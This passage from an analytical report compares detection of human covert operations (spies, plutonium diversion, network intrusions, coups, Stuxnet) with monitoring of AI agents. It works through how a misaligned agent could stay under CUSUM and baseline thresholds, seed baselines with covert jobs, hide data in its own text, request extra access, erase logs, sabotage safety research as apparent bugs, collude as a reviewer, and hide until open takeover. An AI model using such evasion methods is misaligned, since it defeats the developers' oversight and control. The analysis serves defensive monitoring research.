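Pooling observations doesn't help when the imitation is exact. Wang and colleagues describe a channel that outputs random zeros and ones when the transmitter is off. If Alice sends her two symbols equally often, the output still looks like an even mix of zeros and ones, so Willie has nothing to detect and Alice can send at full speed. Similarly, in steganography, Ryabko and Ryabko's *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents systems whose messages have exactly the same statistics as innocent ones, while the amount of hidden information grows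 in proportion to *n*. But the paper also proves that, for some sources of innocent data, any system this fast needs a program whose length grows exponentially.

Researchers disagree about how realistic exact imitation is. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends caution about the square-root law, since models that allow much faster hiding differ from it mainly in their assumptions about which methods are realistic. Barni and colleagues point out that perfect hiding requires knowing the exact distribution of innocent data, which nobody knows for digital photographs. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) links the faster methods to the sender's ability to rewrite the innocent object, whereas a radio transmitter can only add to the noise.

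An AI agent writes its own code, messages and reports, so it may be closer to the sender who can rewrite everything. A language model hiding information in its own text has an advantage over someone altering a photograph, because the innocent text would have come from the same model. It may still lack enough information about its own statistics to imitate them exactly. The agent can also imitate only what it can rewrite. A false job name can look exactly like a real one, but a busy chip draws more power than an idle one, regardless of what is in the job log.

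### Testing continuously

The calculations so far assume that the monitor collects *n* observations and then decides once. Deciding only once is slow if the covert activity is large, and it can miss activity that began late, because the earlier innocent observations dilute it. A sequential test updates its result after every observation and can raise an alarm at any time. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

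The monitor keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each observation, it adds the discrepancy from the expected value and subtracts a fixed allowance, usually half the size of the shift it wants to find. If the total would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + discrepancy − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. During innocent operation, the allowance keeps returning the total towards zero, but a persistent shift larger than the allowance makes it rise. Resetting at zero prevents a long innocent period from producing a large negative total that would hide a later shift.

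A test designed to find a diversion of 0.5% in the cluster would use an allowance of 0.25 percentage points an hour. With an alarm threshold of about 27 percentage points, random errors would cause a false alarm once every 10,000 hours on average. An agent that diverted 500 chips would set off the alarm after about 96 hours, and one that diverted 150 chips would set it off after about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. An agent that diverted 15 chips would set it off after 7,700 hours on average, not much sooner than a false alarm, because the discrepancy is far smaller than the allowance. The company could run a second test with a smaller allowance, which would react more slowly to large diversions but would eventually find smaller ones.

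An agent that knew the allowance could stay just below it, but it would still face the other tests. The square-root law applies to whichever of those tests combines the evidence best.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The IAEA checks whether any has gone missing by comparing the plant's records with what is physically there:

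material unaccounted for = (initial stock + additions) − (removals + final stock)

If a plant handles only sealed, countable items, the result should be zero. In a reprocessing plant it rarely is, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to the equipment.

The IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes that much at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to it. The 2022 edition still gives 1% as the expected error in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material accounting, a value that dates from the 1970s.

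One per cent of a large plant's output is a lot of plutonium. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT calculated what this error would mean for a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, whose planned capacity was 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts the calculation:

detection threshold = 3.29 × 1% × yearly plutonium throughput = 246 kg

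The factor of 3.29 again gives a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Miller's result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year. Rounding this to 8,000 kg would raise the threshold to 263 kg. In either case, more than thirty significant quantities could be missing before yearly accounting would reliably detect the loss. One standard deviation is about 75 kg, so taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

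The IAEA's advisers had recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, with a false alarm rate below 5%, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The agency acknowledged that its accounting couldn't achieve this and adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. Lyman reports that the looser goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, which could mean that the agency had raised its standards or that it wanted to hide how poor the measurements were. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* quotes a similar concern from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about Japan, that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year could remain unaccounted for.

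Defenders of the inspections reply that accounting is only one part of the inspection system. In 1992, a forum of experts from five countries, the European inspectorate and the IAEA concluded that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at large reprocessing plants, according to *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. These include cameras, and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. A thief who evades the accounting still has to get the plutonium out of the building. Kuperman and colleagues agree that such measures are useful but don't think they can replace better accounting, because cameras and seals can't cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and tanks.

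More frequent accounting is the remedy closest to the square-root law. A plant that processes 7,500 kg a year handles about 144 kg a week. A 1% error is 1.4 kg, and the weekly threshold is 4.7 kg, so an abrupt theft of 8 kg would probably be detected. Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly inventories. A gradual theft is harder to detect. If the weekly errors are independent, they add up to about 10 kg over 52 weeks. The yearly threshold is then 34 kg, which is far below 246 kg but still enough for four bombs.

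Even 34 kg is optimistic, because the errors may not be independent. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the error accumulates from week to week. Weekly inventories are also impractical, since Kuperman and colleagues estimate that stopping and measuring a large plant takes about a week. The alternative is to measure the plutonium while it moves through the pipes, which is less accurate.

Discrepancies can remain unexplained for years even after somebody notices them. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the amount of missing plutonium had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but the plant's instruments measured such deposits with an uncertainty of about 15%. According to Lyman, the IAEA couldn't rule out that somebody had taken at least 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator did so only after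 an American campaign group publicized the discrepancy. The clean-out cost $100 million and reduced the missing amount to less than 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had therefore been in the plant all along, but for years nobody could tell from the accounts whether it had been stolen.

At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe. Nobody was trying to hide the loss, but it went unnoticed for eight months, until the plant's accounting staff found an anomaly in March 2005. Several of the safety instruments weren't working, so the first warning came from the accounts, and confirming the leak took another month. Lyman notes that the operator had earlier described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The case is good evidence that accounting can catch losses that other monitors miss, but also that it may do so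 only when the loss is very large.

### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

Plutonium accountants look for a missing quantity, but a pattern of choices can also reveal wrongdoing. In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock exchange NASDAQ quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. They made money from the spread, the difference between the price at which they bought a share and the higher price at which they sold it. If a dealer used only even eighths (whole dollars, quarters and halves), the spread was at least 25 cents, but using odd eighths as well allowed a spread of 12.5 cents.

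*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) found that 70 of 100 heavily traded NASDAQ shares, including Apple, had almost no quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20.125. Similar shares on other American exchanges had plenty. No single quote was suspicious, because a price of $20.25 is as legitimate as one of $20.125. But if a dealer were equally likely to use odd and even eighths, the chance of 20 independent quotes all being even would be about one in a million. Real quotes aren't independent, since a dealer may leave the same price up for hours, but there were so many that chance could not explain the pattern.

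The quotes were public, so anyone could have counted them earlier. The counts were informative because the other exchanges provided a baseline. Without one, somebody might have concluded that round prices were just convenient. Christie and Schultz found that neither convenience nor differences in trading activity accounted for the gap, and they raised the possibility that the dealers were implicitly colluding.

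Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a later paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in Microsoft and several other shares sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The sudden change made an innocent explanation harder to believe, but it also shows how quickly wrongdoers can adapt once they know what test is being used.

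Counting the quotes revealed the pattern but could not show whether the dealers had an agreement or had each learned to follow a profitable custom. Attribution required recordings, obtained in a Justice Department investigation, of traders pressing one another to keep to the convention. The department sued 24 firms in 1996, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. Investors later received about $1 billion in a separate settlement.

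### Complete logs and moving baselines

A developer can log every command its agents run, which gives it far more data on them than the IAEA has on plutonium. Pooling many alarms can therefore provide strong evidence even when each alarm is unreliable. In the earlier example of a cluster with 10,000 jobs a day, a monitor flagged nine covert jobs along with about 100 innocent ones. If the normal number of alarms is 100 a day, with a standard deviation of about 10, nine extra alarms put the daily count 0.9 standard deviations above normal. Over two weeks, the combined count is 3.4 standard deviations above normal, which is enough to conclude that something is wrong without investigating any individual alarm.

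Staff can't tell from the total which alarms are real, but with complete logs they can sort the alarms by agent, account or time of day. If all nine extra alarms come from a group of agents that normally causes two a day, the group stands out. An agent can avoid this by spreading its jobs over many groups, but it then needs more accomplices or more false names. Staff can also check the logs against records the agents don't control, such as electricity meter readings.

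All of this depends on knowing the normal number of alarms. If a software update raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the monitor flags about ten more innocent jobs a day, which looks the same as ten covert jobs. AI companies change their models, tools and workloads all the time, and they have to measure the baseline again after each change. Earlier records then lose much of their value, so *n* may never become very large.

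When a monitor learns its baseline from a short period, the error in that baseline also limits all later tests. Suppose a company estimates the cluster's normal power from 100 hours known to be free of covert activity. If each hourly measurement has an error of 1.5%, the estimate is uncertain by 0.15%, or 150 chips. An agent can then divert 150 chips indefinitely without the evidence exceeding one standard deviation. Over 10,000 hours it can take 1.5 million chip-hours, ten times what it could take at the same level of evidence if the company knew the baseline exactly.

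The company may have no period that it can be sure was free of covert activity. Wang and colleagues describe a transmitter that sends meaningless signals whenever it has no message, so the start of a real message causes no visible change. Agents that had run unnecessary jobs since their first day would have a similar advantage, because the monitor's baseline for normal operation would include those jobs.

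Physical quantities are safer in this respect. Plutonium that enters a plant must either leave or remain there, and the company can measure a chip's power use before any agent has access to the chip. No comparable rule sets how many test runs a programming task should need or how long an agent's reports should be.

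## How long spies and network intruders stay undetected

Pooling weak evidence works only if there is enough of it. An employee who reads secret files for her job and passes some to a foreign government a few times a year leaves very little evidence. Many of the longest covert operations also have few participants, access that looks legitimate, and little activity. The best data on how long such operations last concern spies inside governments and intruders in computer networks.

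### American spies since 1947

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) uses public records to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It groups them by the year they began.

| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
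| Under 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| 1 to 5 years | 34% | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% | 27% |

Overall, 44% of the spies failed at the first attempt or lasted less than a year, but more than a quarter went on for at least five years. The risk seems to fall with time. Of the 155 people who passed information, about a quarter stopped within a year, a hazard rate of 28% a year. Among those who got through the first year, the rate was about 18% a year over the next four. This may be because spies become more skilful or because the careless ones drop out early.

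Finding a buyer is probably a spy's most dangerous step. In the 1980s, 39% of the spies in Herbig's study began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watched the entrances of likely buyers' embassies and tried to tap their phones. In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) counted at least 16 people since 1976 who had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. FBI agents posing as Soviets met them, bought what they had and arrested them. Another would-be spy threw a package of classified papers over the embassy wall, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department.

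Taylor and Snow studied 139 Americans charged with spying. Excluding defectors, 23% of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were on their first attempt, compared with 38% from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow attribute much of this increase to a 1978 law that let a special court approve wiretaps in secret, which made the recordings easier to use at trial. But the spies had also changed. According to Herbig, many spies in the 1980s were young enlisted volunteers who wanted money and usually failed, and they would have been easier to catch under any law.

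Part of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, must come from how the data were collected. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who began in the 1990s and is still hidden isn't in the data. The most recent group also includes more people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, and their careers may be shorter than those of traditional spies.

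Some spies leave no evidence at work and are discovered through the people they dealt with. Hassan Abujihaad, a sailor in the US Navy, began writing to a jihadist website in 2000. Years later, British police raided the home of the site's founder and found a disk with the planned route of Abujihaad's battle group. A former roommate, arrested over a separate plot, also told investigators about him. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, five years after he had left the Navy with an honourable discharge.

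### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Three of the most damaging American spies lasted much longer than most, and their employers missed signs that look obvious in hindsight.

| | Aldrich Ames | Robert Hanssen | Ana Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | CIA | FBI | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Worked for | Soviet Union, then Russia | Soviet Union, then Russia | Cuba |
| Active | 1985–1994 | 1979–2001, with long breaks | 1985–2001 |
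| Missed signs | Unexplained wealth | A relative's warning, computer misuse | A colleague's warning |
| Decisive evidence | Bank deposits that matched his meetings | A file from a former Russian officer | Intercepted Cuban communications |

Ames did most of his damage early. In June 1985, about two months after he first approached the Soviets, he gave them the names of nearly all the important Soviet agents he knew of. Taylor and Snow attribute at least ten deaths and the failure of scores of operations to his spying. The CIA soon noticed that its agents were disappearing, but identifying Ames as the cause took eight years. According to Taylor and Snow, the FBI was looking for a spy inside the CIA by 1987, gave up in 1989, resumed in 1991 and identified Ames in March 1993. Investigators then needed nearly another year to gather enough evidence for a trial.

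Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of $62,000. Colleagues believed that his wife's family was rich, and he passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. An investigator made the breakthrough by comparing his bank records with his calendar and seeing that large deposits had followed his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA had approved those lunches as part of his job. Some accounts also credit a Russian source with helping to expose him.

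Hanssen was less active, leaving packages for the Soviets and Russians just over 20 times in 22 years. He always used hidden drop sites, and for most of that time they didn't know his name. The packages contained about 6,000 pages, including details of American plans for surviving a nuclear war. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor that Hanssen might be spying, but nobody followed it up. When Hanssen broke into a superior's computer a few years later, the FBI accepted his explanation that he was demonstrating a security flaw. Investigators spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer instead. In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file containing a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints on it.

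Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in 1984, and she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the next year as an analyst, eventually becoming its leading specialist on Cuba. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, which left even less to find; a search of her bag would have revealed nothing. She gave Cuba the names of four undercover American officers. She had passed a lie-detector test, and when a colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, she talked her way out of an interview with a security officer. American intelligence later learned from intercepted Cuban communications that Cuba had an agent in Washington who had visited the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The same security officer compared such clues with the agency's records, and hers was one of the names that matched.

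The decisive evidence against Hanssen and Montes came from the foreign governments they spied for. Hiding from their employers was evidently easier than keeping every trace out of a foreign service's files and radio traffic. These are only three cases, famous because they lasted so long, but John Walker's is similar. Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for the Soviets for nearly twenty years until his former wife reported him to the FBI.

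### Dwell times in computer networks

Network intrusions are much more common than known spies, and security firms publish figures on them every year. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. According to *M-Trends 2026*, intruders in the cases it investigated in 2025 were in the network for a median of 14 days before being detected.

| Year | Median dwell time in days |
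|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2017 | 101 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Ransomware explains part of this long decline. Criminals who use it lock a victim's data and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that in 44% of ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers. Across all types of intrusion, attackers announced themselves in 14% of cases, after a median of seven days. In 2024 the median was five days, compared with 26 when an outside body such as the police told the victim, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

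But announcements can't fully explain the change. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 6% in 2011, and their median time to discovery was nine days, down from 56 in 2015. Defenders have probably become faster, but more intruders may also be doing things that are easy to notice, such as deleting backups within days of breaking in, instead of only reading e-mail.

The median is a poor guide to how long the quietest intruders stay undetected. If every intrusion had the same constant hazard rate, a median of 14 days would mean a rate of about 5% a day, and only about one intrusion in 70 million would last a year, but 6% did. The figures must therefore combine very different operations, like the careless and careful ones in the earlier example. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes a growing split between criminals who want an immediate impact and spies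 who want to stay in the network. The median for espionage was 122 days, almost nine times the overall figure. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that intruders install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run, lasted 393 days on average.

The median rose from 11 to 14 days largely because of long espionage cases and North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. Spies may have become better at hiding, but the rise could also come from defenders finding more long-running break-ins, because the median includes only those that have been discovered.

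### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Russian intelligence had access to the software company SolarWinds by September 2019. That autumn it tested its changes to Orion, the company's network-management program, and from March 2020 customers received updates that contained a hidden way into their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed them. The malicious code waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic.

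The intruders went further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or 0.6% of the networks open to them. This restraint probably helped them stay hidden. The US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, but the investigation didn't uncover the wider operation. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered it that December, about fifteen months after the first break-in. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to log in to an employee's account.

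Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese government, mostly logs in with stolen passwords and uses the administrative tools already on a machine, so there is little malicious software to find. Microsoft made the group's activities public in May 2023, after an investigation of a break-in at an American port led it to other victims. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. An electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, had intruders in its network for more than 300 days and learned of them only when the FBI called. The group had apparently done no damage for its victims to notice. The agencies believe it wanted the ability to disrupt power, water and transport in a future conflict.

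### Does quiet mean harmless?

Both records suggest that less active operations last longer, but not that agents achieve more by being less active. Suppose an agent faces a 5% risk of exposure each year whatever it does, for example because someone on the other side might defect, and each of its actions adds a 2% risk. If it takes *r* actions a year, its hazard rate is 0.05 + 0.02*r*, and it takes an average of *r* ÷ (0.05 + 0.02*r*) actions before it is exposed, which increases with *r*.

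| Actions per year | Hazard rate per year | Average time to exposure | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 14 years | 14 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 years | 40 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 11 months | 48 |

The least active agent survives longest but takes the fewest actions overall, because the background risk continues while it waits. The average can't exceed 50 actions, however busy the agent is. Going slowly therefore makes sense only if acting often makes each action riskier, as it does when the actions form a pattern, or if the agent has to wait for something worth doing. Spies often have both reasons. Hanssen could pass on only what crossed his desk or what he could find in the files, and weekly drops would have given the FBI many more chances to see him.

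The formula counts actions without measuring how much harm each one does. Hanssen's packages averaged about 300 pages. The list of names Ames handed over in a single delivery in June 1985 probably led to more deaths than everything he did in the following nine years. A monitor that caught him at his tenth meeting would have been too late to help those agents. The claim that quiet access is harmless is therefore wrong when one action can do great damage, and more plausible when the harm requires a long series of actions, such as diverting computing power a few chips at a time.

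The Ames case also shows how doing a lot of damage can expose a spy. The Soviets arrested so many agents so quickly that the CIA started looking for a leak. If the Soviets had arrested one a year, Ames might have lasted longer.

### Would an AI insider be harder to catch?

Like the long-lived spies, an AI agent inside a company has legitimate access and can do mostly what its employer asks and only occasionally something else. Martin and Mercer think it might be harder to detect than a human insider, because it is fast, may know every past case, and can take in enormous amounts of information. Organisations deploy AI systems largely for this last ability, so they tend to give them access to far more data than any employee has. An AI could also gain more access over time, for example by telling a manager that it can't finish a task without another password, which would be hard to distinguish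 from an honest request. If it can write and run programs, it could also create new hidden routes for moving data out.

Martin and Mercer's other reason is that AI is unfamiliar. Colleagues can notice that someone drinks heavily or is suddenly rich, but nobody knows what the early signs of an AI insider would look like. This puts defenders at a disadvantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Martin and Mercer admit that security specialists still lack reliable predictors for people, and warning signs about Ames, Hanssen and Montes led to nothing for years.

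A greater advantage for a misaligned AI may be that, if it acts only for itself, it has no one to report to. It doesn't need to find a buyer, which is where many human spies fail. No foreign service has a file on it that a defector could sell, and there are no payments to trace. The best comparison is then with the 155 people in Herbig's study who did pass information, 36% of whom lasted five years or more. That figure may be too low for such an AI, since many of the 155 were caught through their dealings with a foreign service. An AI working for a foreign government would face these risks too.

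There are also reasons to expect an AI insider to be easier to catch. Montes took secrets home in her head and met her Cuban contacts in restaurants, where her employer couldn't watch her. An AI agent is never away from the computers it runs on, and a developer that controls those computers can record everything the agent reads, writes and sends. The agent may be able to keep a plan out of its written reasoning, but it has to use a tool or a network connection to act on the plan.

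Logs help expose a spy or intruder only if someone examines them in time. Hanssen regularly searched the FBI's case database for his own name and his drop sites to check whether he was under suspicion. The system logged these searches, but nobody reviewed the logs until he had become a suspect for other reasons. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days. In a BRICKSTORM case of average length, a company with that policy would have lost the records of roughly the first 300 days by the time the investigation started. Intruders had removed some of their traces in about a quarter of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and an AI agent with enough access to its own logs could do the same.

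The North Korean workers may be the closest human parallel. They do real jobs remotely, under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for their government. Their employers deal with them only online and could log most of what they do on company systems. Even so, the median time to discovery was 122 days, and several went undetected for more than a year. Most of these employers were probably not looking for impostors, so a developer that actively monitors its agents should do better. But an AI agent that works ten times as fast as a person could do more than three years of human work in 122 days.

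Repeated testing that might make a copy of a model confess could also catch a copy misbehaving. Ames and Montes took only a few lie-detector tests in their careers and knew when they were being tested, whereas a developer could present the same temptation thousands of times, disguised as ordinary work. FBI agents used a similar disguise when they posed as Soviet buyers, and it worked because the would-be spies couldn't tell the agents from real buyers.

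Detection also depends on who does the checking. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Hanssen, who was himself spying for the Soviets, to review old cases for signs of a Soviet spy in its ranks. Developers now use AI models to review logs that are too long for people to read, and some of these models are copies or close relatives of the agents that produced the logs. If the agents are misaligned, the reviewer may share their aims and, like Hanssen, have a reason to report that it found nothing.

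## Hidden preparation, visible effects and open action

A spy can copy documents for years without changing anything others would notice, but overthrowing a government, wrecking a factory or taking control of a company has visible effects that can expose whoever is responsible. How much this limits a misaligned AI depends on what stays hidden once the effects appear, and on whether the AI still needs to hide by then.

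### American attempts to overthrow governments

American foreign policy during the Cold War provides one of the fullest records of attempts to make large changes in secret. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) uses declassified documents to identify 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Of the covert attempts, 25 (39%) brought an American-backed government to power. Four of the open attempts succeeded, but six cases are too few for a firm comparison. Four of the six open attempts followed failed covert attempts against the same country.

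In more than 70% of the covert attempts, someone publicly accused the United States of interfering while the attempt was under way. In an interview on Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs, O'Rourke adds that in many more cases the target government knew and said nothing. Some Soviet allies kept quiet because they had infiltrated the operation and wanted to learn more about it, while others feared that an accusation would make their domestic opponents look strong. Parties that had won elections with American money also had good reason not to speak.

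The 70% figure is a rough guide to how often such operations are detected. An accusation isn't proof, and the Soviet Union and its allies accused the United States of so much that people may have learned little from one more accusation. O'Rourke also counted a case only if at least three government documents confirmed it, and doesn't claim to have found all such cases. The missing cases were probably better hidden than the ones she found, so the true share that drew accusations may be lower than 70%.

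Success depended heavily on the method. Some campaigns used more than one.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Influencing elections | 16 | 12 |
| Supporting military coups | 13 | 9 |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 |

O'Rourke attributes much of this pattern to a trade-off between size and secrecy. Armed dissidents were usually weak, and the United States struggled to give them enough help without revealing its role. Coups and elections needed less help because the officers or parties were already strong, and some of them would probably have won without it. The trade-off also fits the success rates by target, which were about 10% against Soviet allies and 70% against American ones. However, when O'Rourke tested many factors together, a country's material strength did not clearly predict the outcome. O'Rourke thinks this is because strength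 overlaps with alliances and type of government. That explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for the trade-off is still weaker than the table suggests.

In the 1953 coup in Iran, the CIA and British intelligence relied mostly on Iranian officers, politicians and crowds who were already in Tehran. Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh fell within days of the first move against him. The American role became widely known long before the CIA formally admitted it. *CIA documents acknowledge its role in Iran's 1953 coup* reports that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright referred to it openly in 2000 and President Obama in 2009. The CIA first formally acknowledged its role in 2013, on the coup's sixtieth anniversary, although its website had listed a "CIA-assisted coup" the year before, according to *Documents detail CIA's role in 1953 coup in Iran*.

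For its invasion of Cuba, the CIA had to build a small army of Cuban exiles, which it trained in Florida and Guatemala. Several mainstream American newspapers wrote about the camps before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Fidel Castro's forces killed 200 of them and captured 1,197, according to CBS News' *New Light Shed On Cuba Fiasco*. That October, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, concluded that the $46 million project had gone ahead under a "pathetic illusion" of deniability. The preparation took months and was visible, whereas in Iran the visible part began with the coup and was over before most people could respond.

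### Knowing without acknowledging

The plausible deniability that Kirkpatrick had in mind was official policy. A 1948 US National Security Council directive required covert operations to hide the government's responsibility, and to let it "plausibly disclaim" that responsibility if someone uncovered them.

*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that many famous covert operations never met this standard. The public or the target could see who was behind them, but the sponsoring government refused to say so. In 1964, British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove that Britain was responsible, and "deniable" if there was some evidence but the government could still deny it. In the mid-1960s, Britain ran a secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen, and President Nasser knew enough about it to send the people in charge a Christmas card.

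Governments tolerated these open secrets partly because acknowledging them would have created pressure to escalate. As long as a superpower didn't admit what it was doing in a third country, its rival could avoid a public confrontation that might have led to war. Sometimes the sponsor wanted people to know. The British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on the Soviet Union to seek a settlement. Cormac and Aldrich admit that some operations have stayed secret and so can't appear in their account. Their evidence is therefore better for showing that secrecy was often unnecessary than for judging how often it was possible.

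In these cases the target detected the action, correctly identified who was responsible, and chose a limited response. An AI developer has less reason for restraint because it can switch off its own agents without risking a war. But it may still lose a lot by responding, since the agents may be doing valuable work, a product may be due, and an announcement could frighten customers or attract regulators. A misaligned agent might then need only an excuse that a busy manager would like to believe, such as a software fault. The parallel with states is strongest where the people who discover the problem would also lose out by stopping it.

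States can also survive many failures. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, Ryan Grauer points out that the first eighteen American attempts to overthrow governments in the Soviet camp all failed. He finds it hard to explain why a rational government kept trying. One reason may be that failure did the United States little harm, since Albania or Poland could not shut down the CIA. A developer that catches a misaligned model can withdraw it, retrain it and search for similar behaviour in other models, so an AI may get far fewer attempts.

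### Damage that looks like an accident

People can also see an effect without realising that someone caused it deliberately. The computer worm Stuxnet attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the control room received normal readings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites reports that the worm led Iran to take about 1,000 centrifuges out of service.

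International inspectors could see by early 2010 that Iran was removing unusual numbers of centrifuges. A security company in Belarus didn't find the worm until that June, on computers outside the plant. Researchers worked out around November that it was built to interfere with motors like those in centrifuges. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had made it. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

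The damage to Iran's centrifuges came to light first, then its cause, and finally who was behind it. Iran's engineers had trouble recognizing the sabotage because centrifuges of that type often broke anyway. An AI agent trying to slow down research on detecting misalignment could similarly introduce small errors into experiments. The researchers would probably suspect ordinary bugs, at least until the errors became more common than usual or always affected the same project.

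This kind of concealment suits sabotage better than construction. A machine can break for many innocent reasons, but a new data centre or a transfer of control over a company's servers can't be passed off as an accident. Stuxnet didn't stop the enrichment programme, and experts disagree about how much delay it caused. An agent that limits itself to damage that looks accidental gives up many larger goals.

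### Hiding until it is too late to respond

These limits matter less if an agent can stop hiding once it is strong enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI takeover with a covert preparation phase and an overt implementation phase. In the first, the AI hides its aims, and perhaps some of its abilities, because people could still stop it. In the second, it acts openly because people can no longer stop it, even though everyone can see the effects.

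O'Rourke's data contain a weak parallel. In the ten years after a failed covert attempt, the United States had a military dispute with the target country in 50% of cases. After a successful attempt, it did so in 5.6% of cases, about the same as the 5.2% for countries where it had not intervened. One explanation is that success removed the government that would have retaliated. The failures were concentrated among Soviet allies, which were more likely to clash with the United States anyway. However, the effect of failure remained when O'Rourke compared the targets with similar countries.

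Military coups have the structure that Bostrom describes. A few officers prepare in secret, and most of the soldiers who take part learn what is happening only when they receive their orders. The plotters then try to seize the leader, communications and the main government buildings before loyal units can organise. Officers outside the plot have to decide quickly which side will win, and many wait. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

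O'Rourke cites a study by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne that found an average success rate of 48% for coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. The study counts only attempts that reached the open stage, so it excludes plots that the authorities stopped beforehand. If the authorities stopped half of all plots before that stage, the chance of success from the start of planning would be 24%.

Chin uses the Chilean coup of September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden loss of control to an AI. The army overthrew President Salvador Allende after 46 years of democratic rule, only six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. Chin says an AI takeover might similarly come with few detectable signs. But the coup is a better example of a failure to respond than of a failure to detect. A tank regiment had already tried to overthrow Allende in June 1973, so he had reason to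 fear another attempt. As Chin also says, he could do little to stop the military from turning against him.

Coup plotters need so little preparation because the army already has weapons, barracks and a chain of command. Building an equivalent force in secret would take years, and the exiles' camps in Guatemala show how hard it is to hide even a small one. An AI that has to acquire its own money, machines and helpers is in the exiles' position, while one that already runs an organisation's computers or weapons is in a position closer to that of the plotters.

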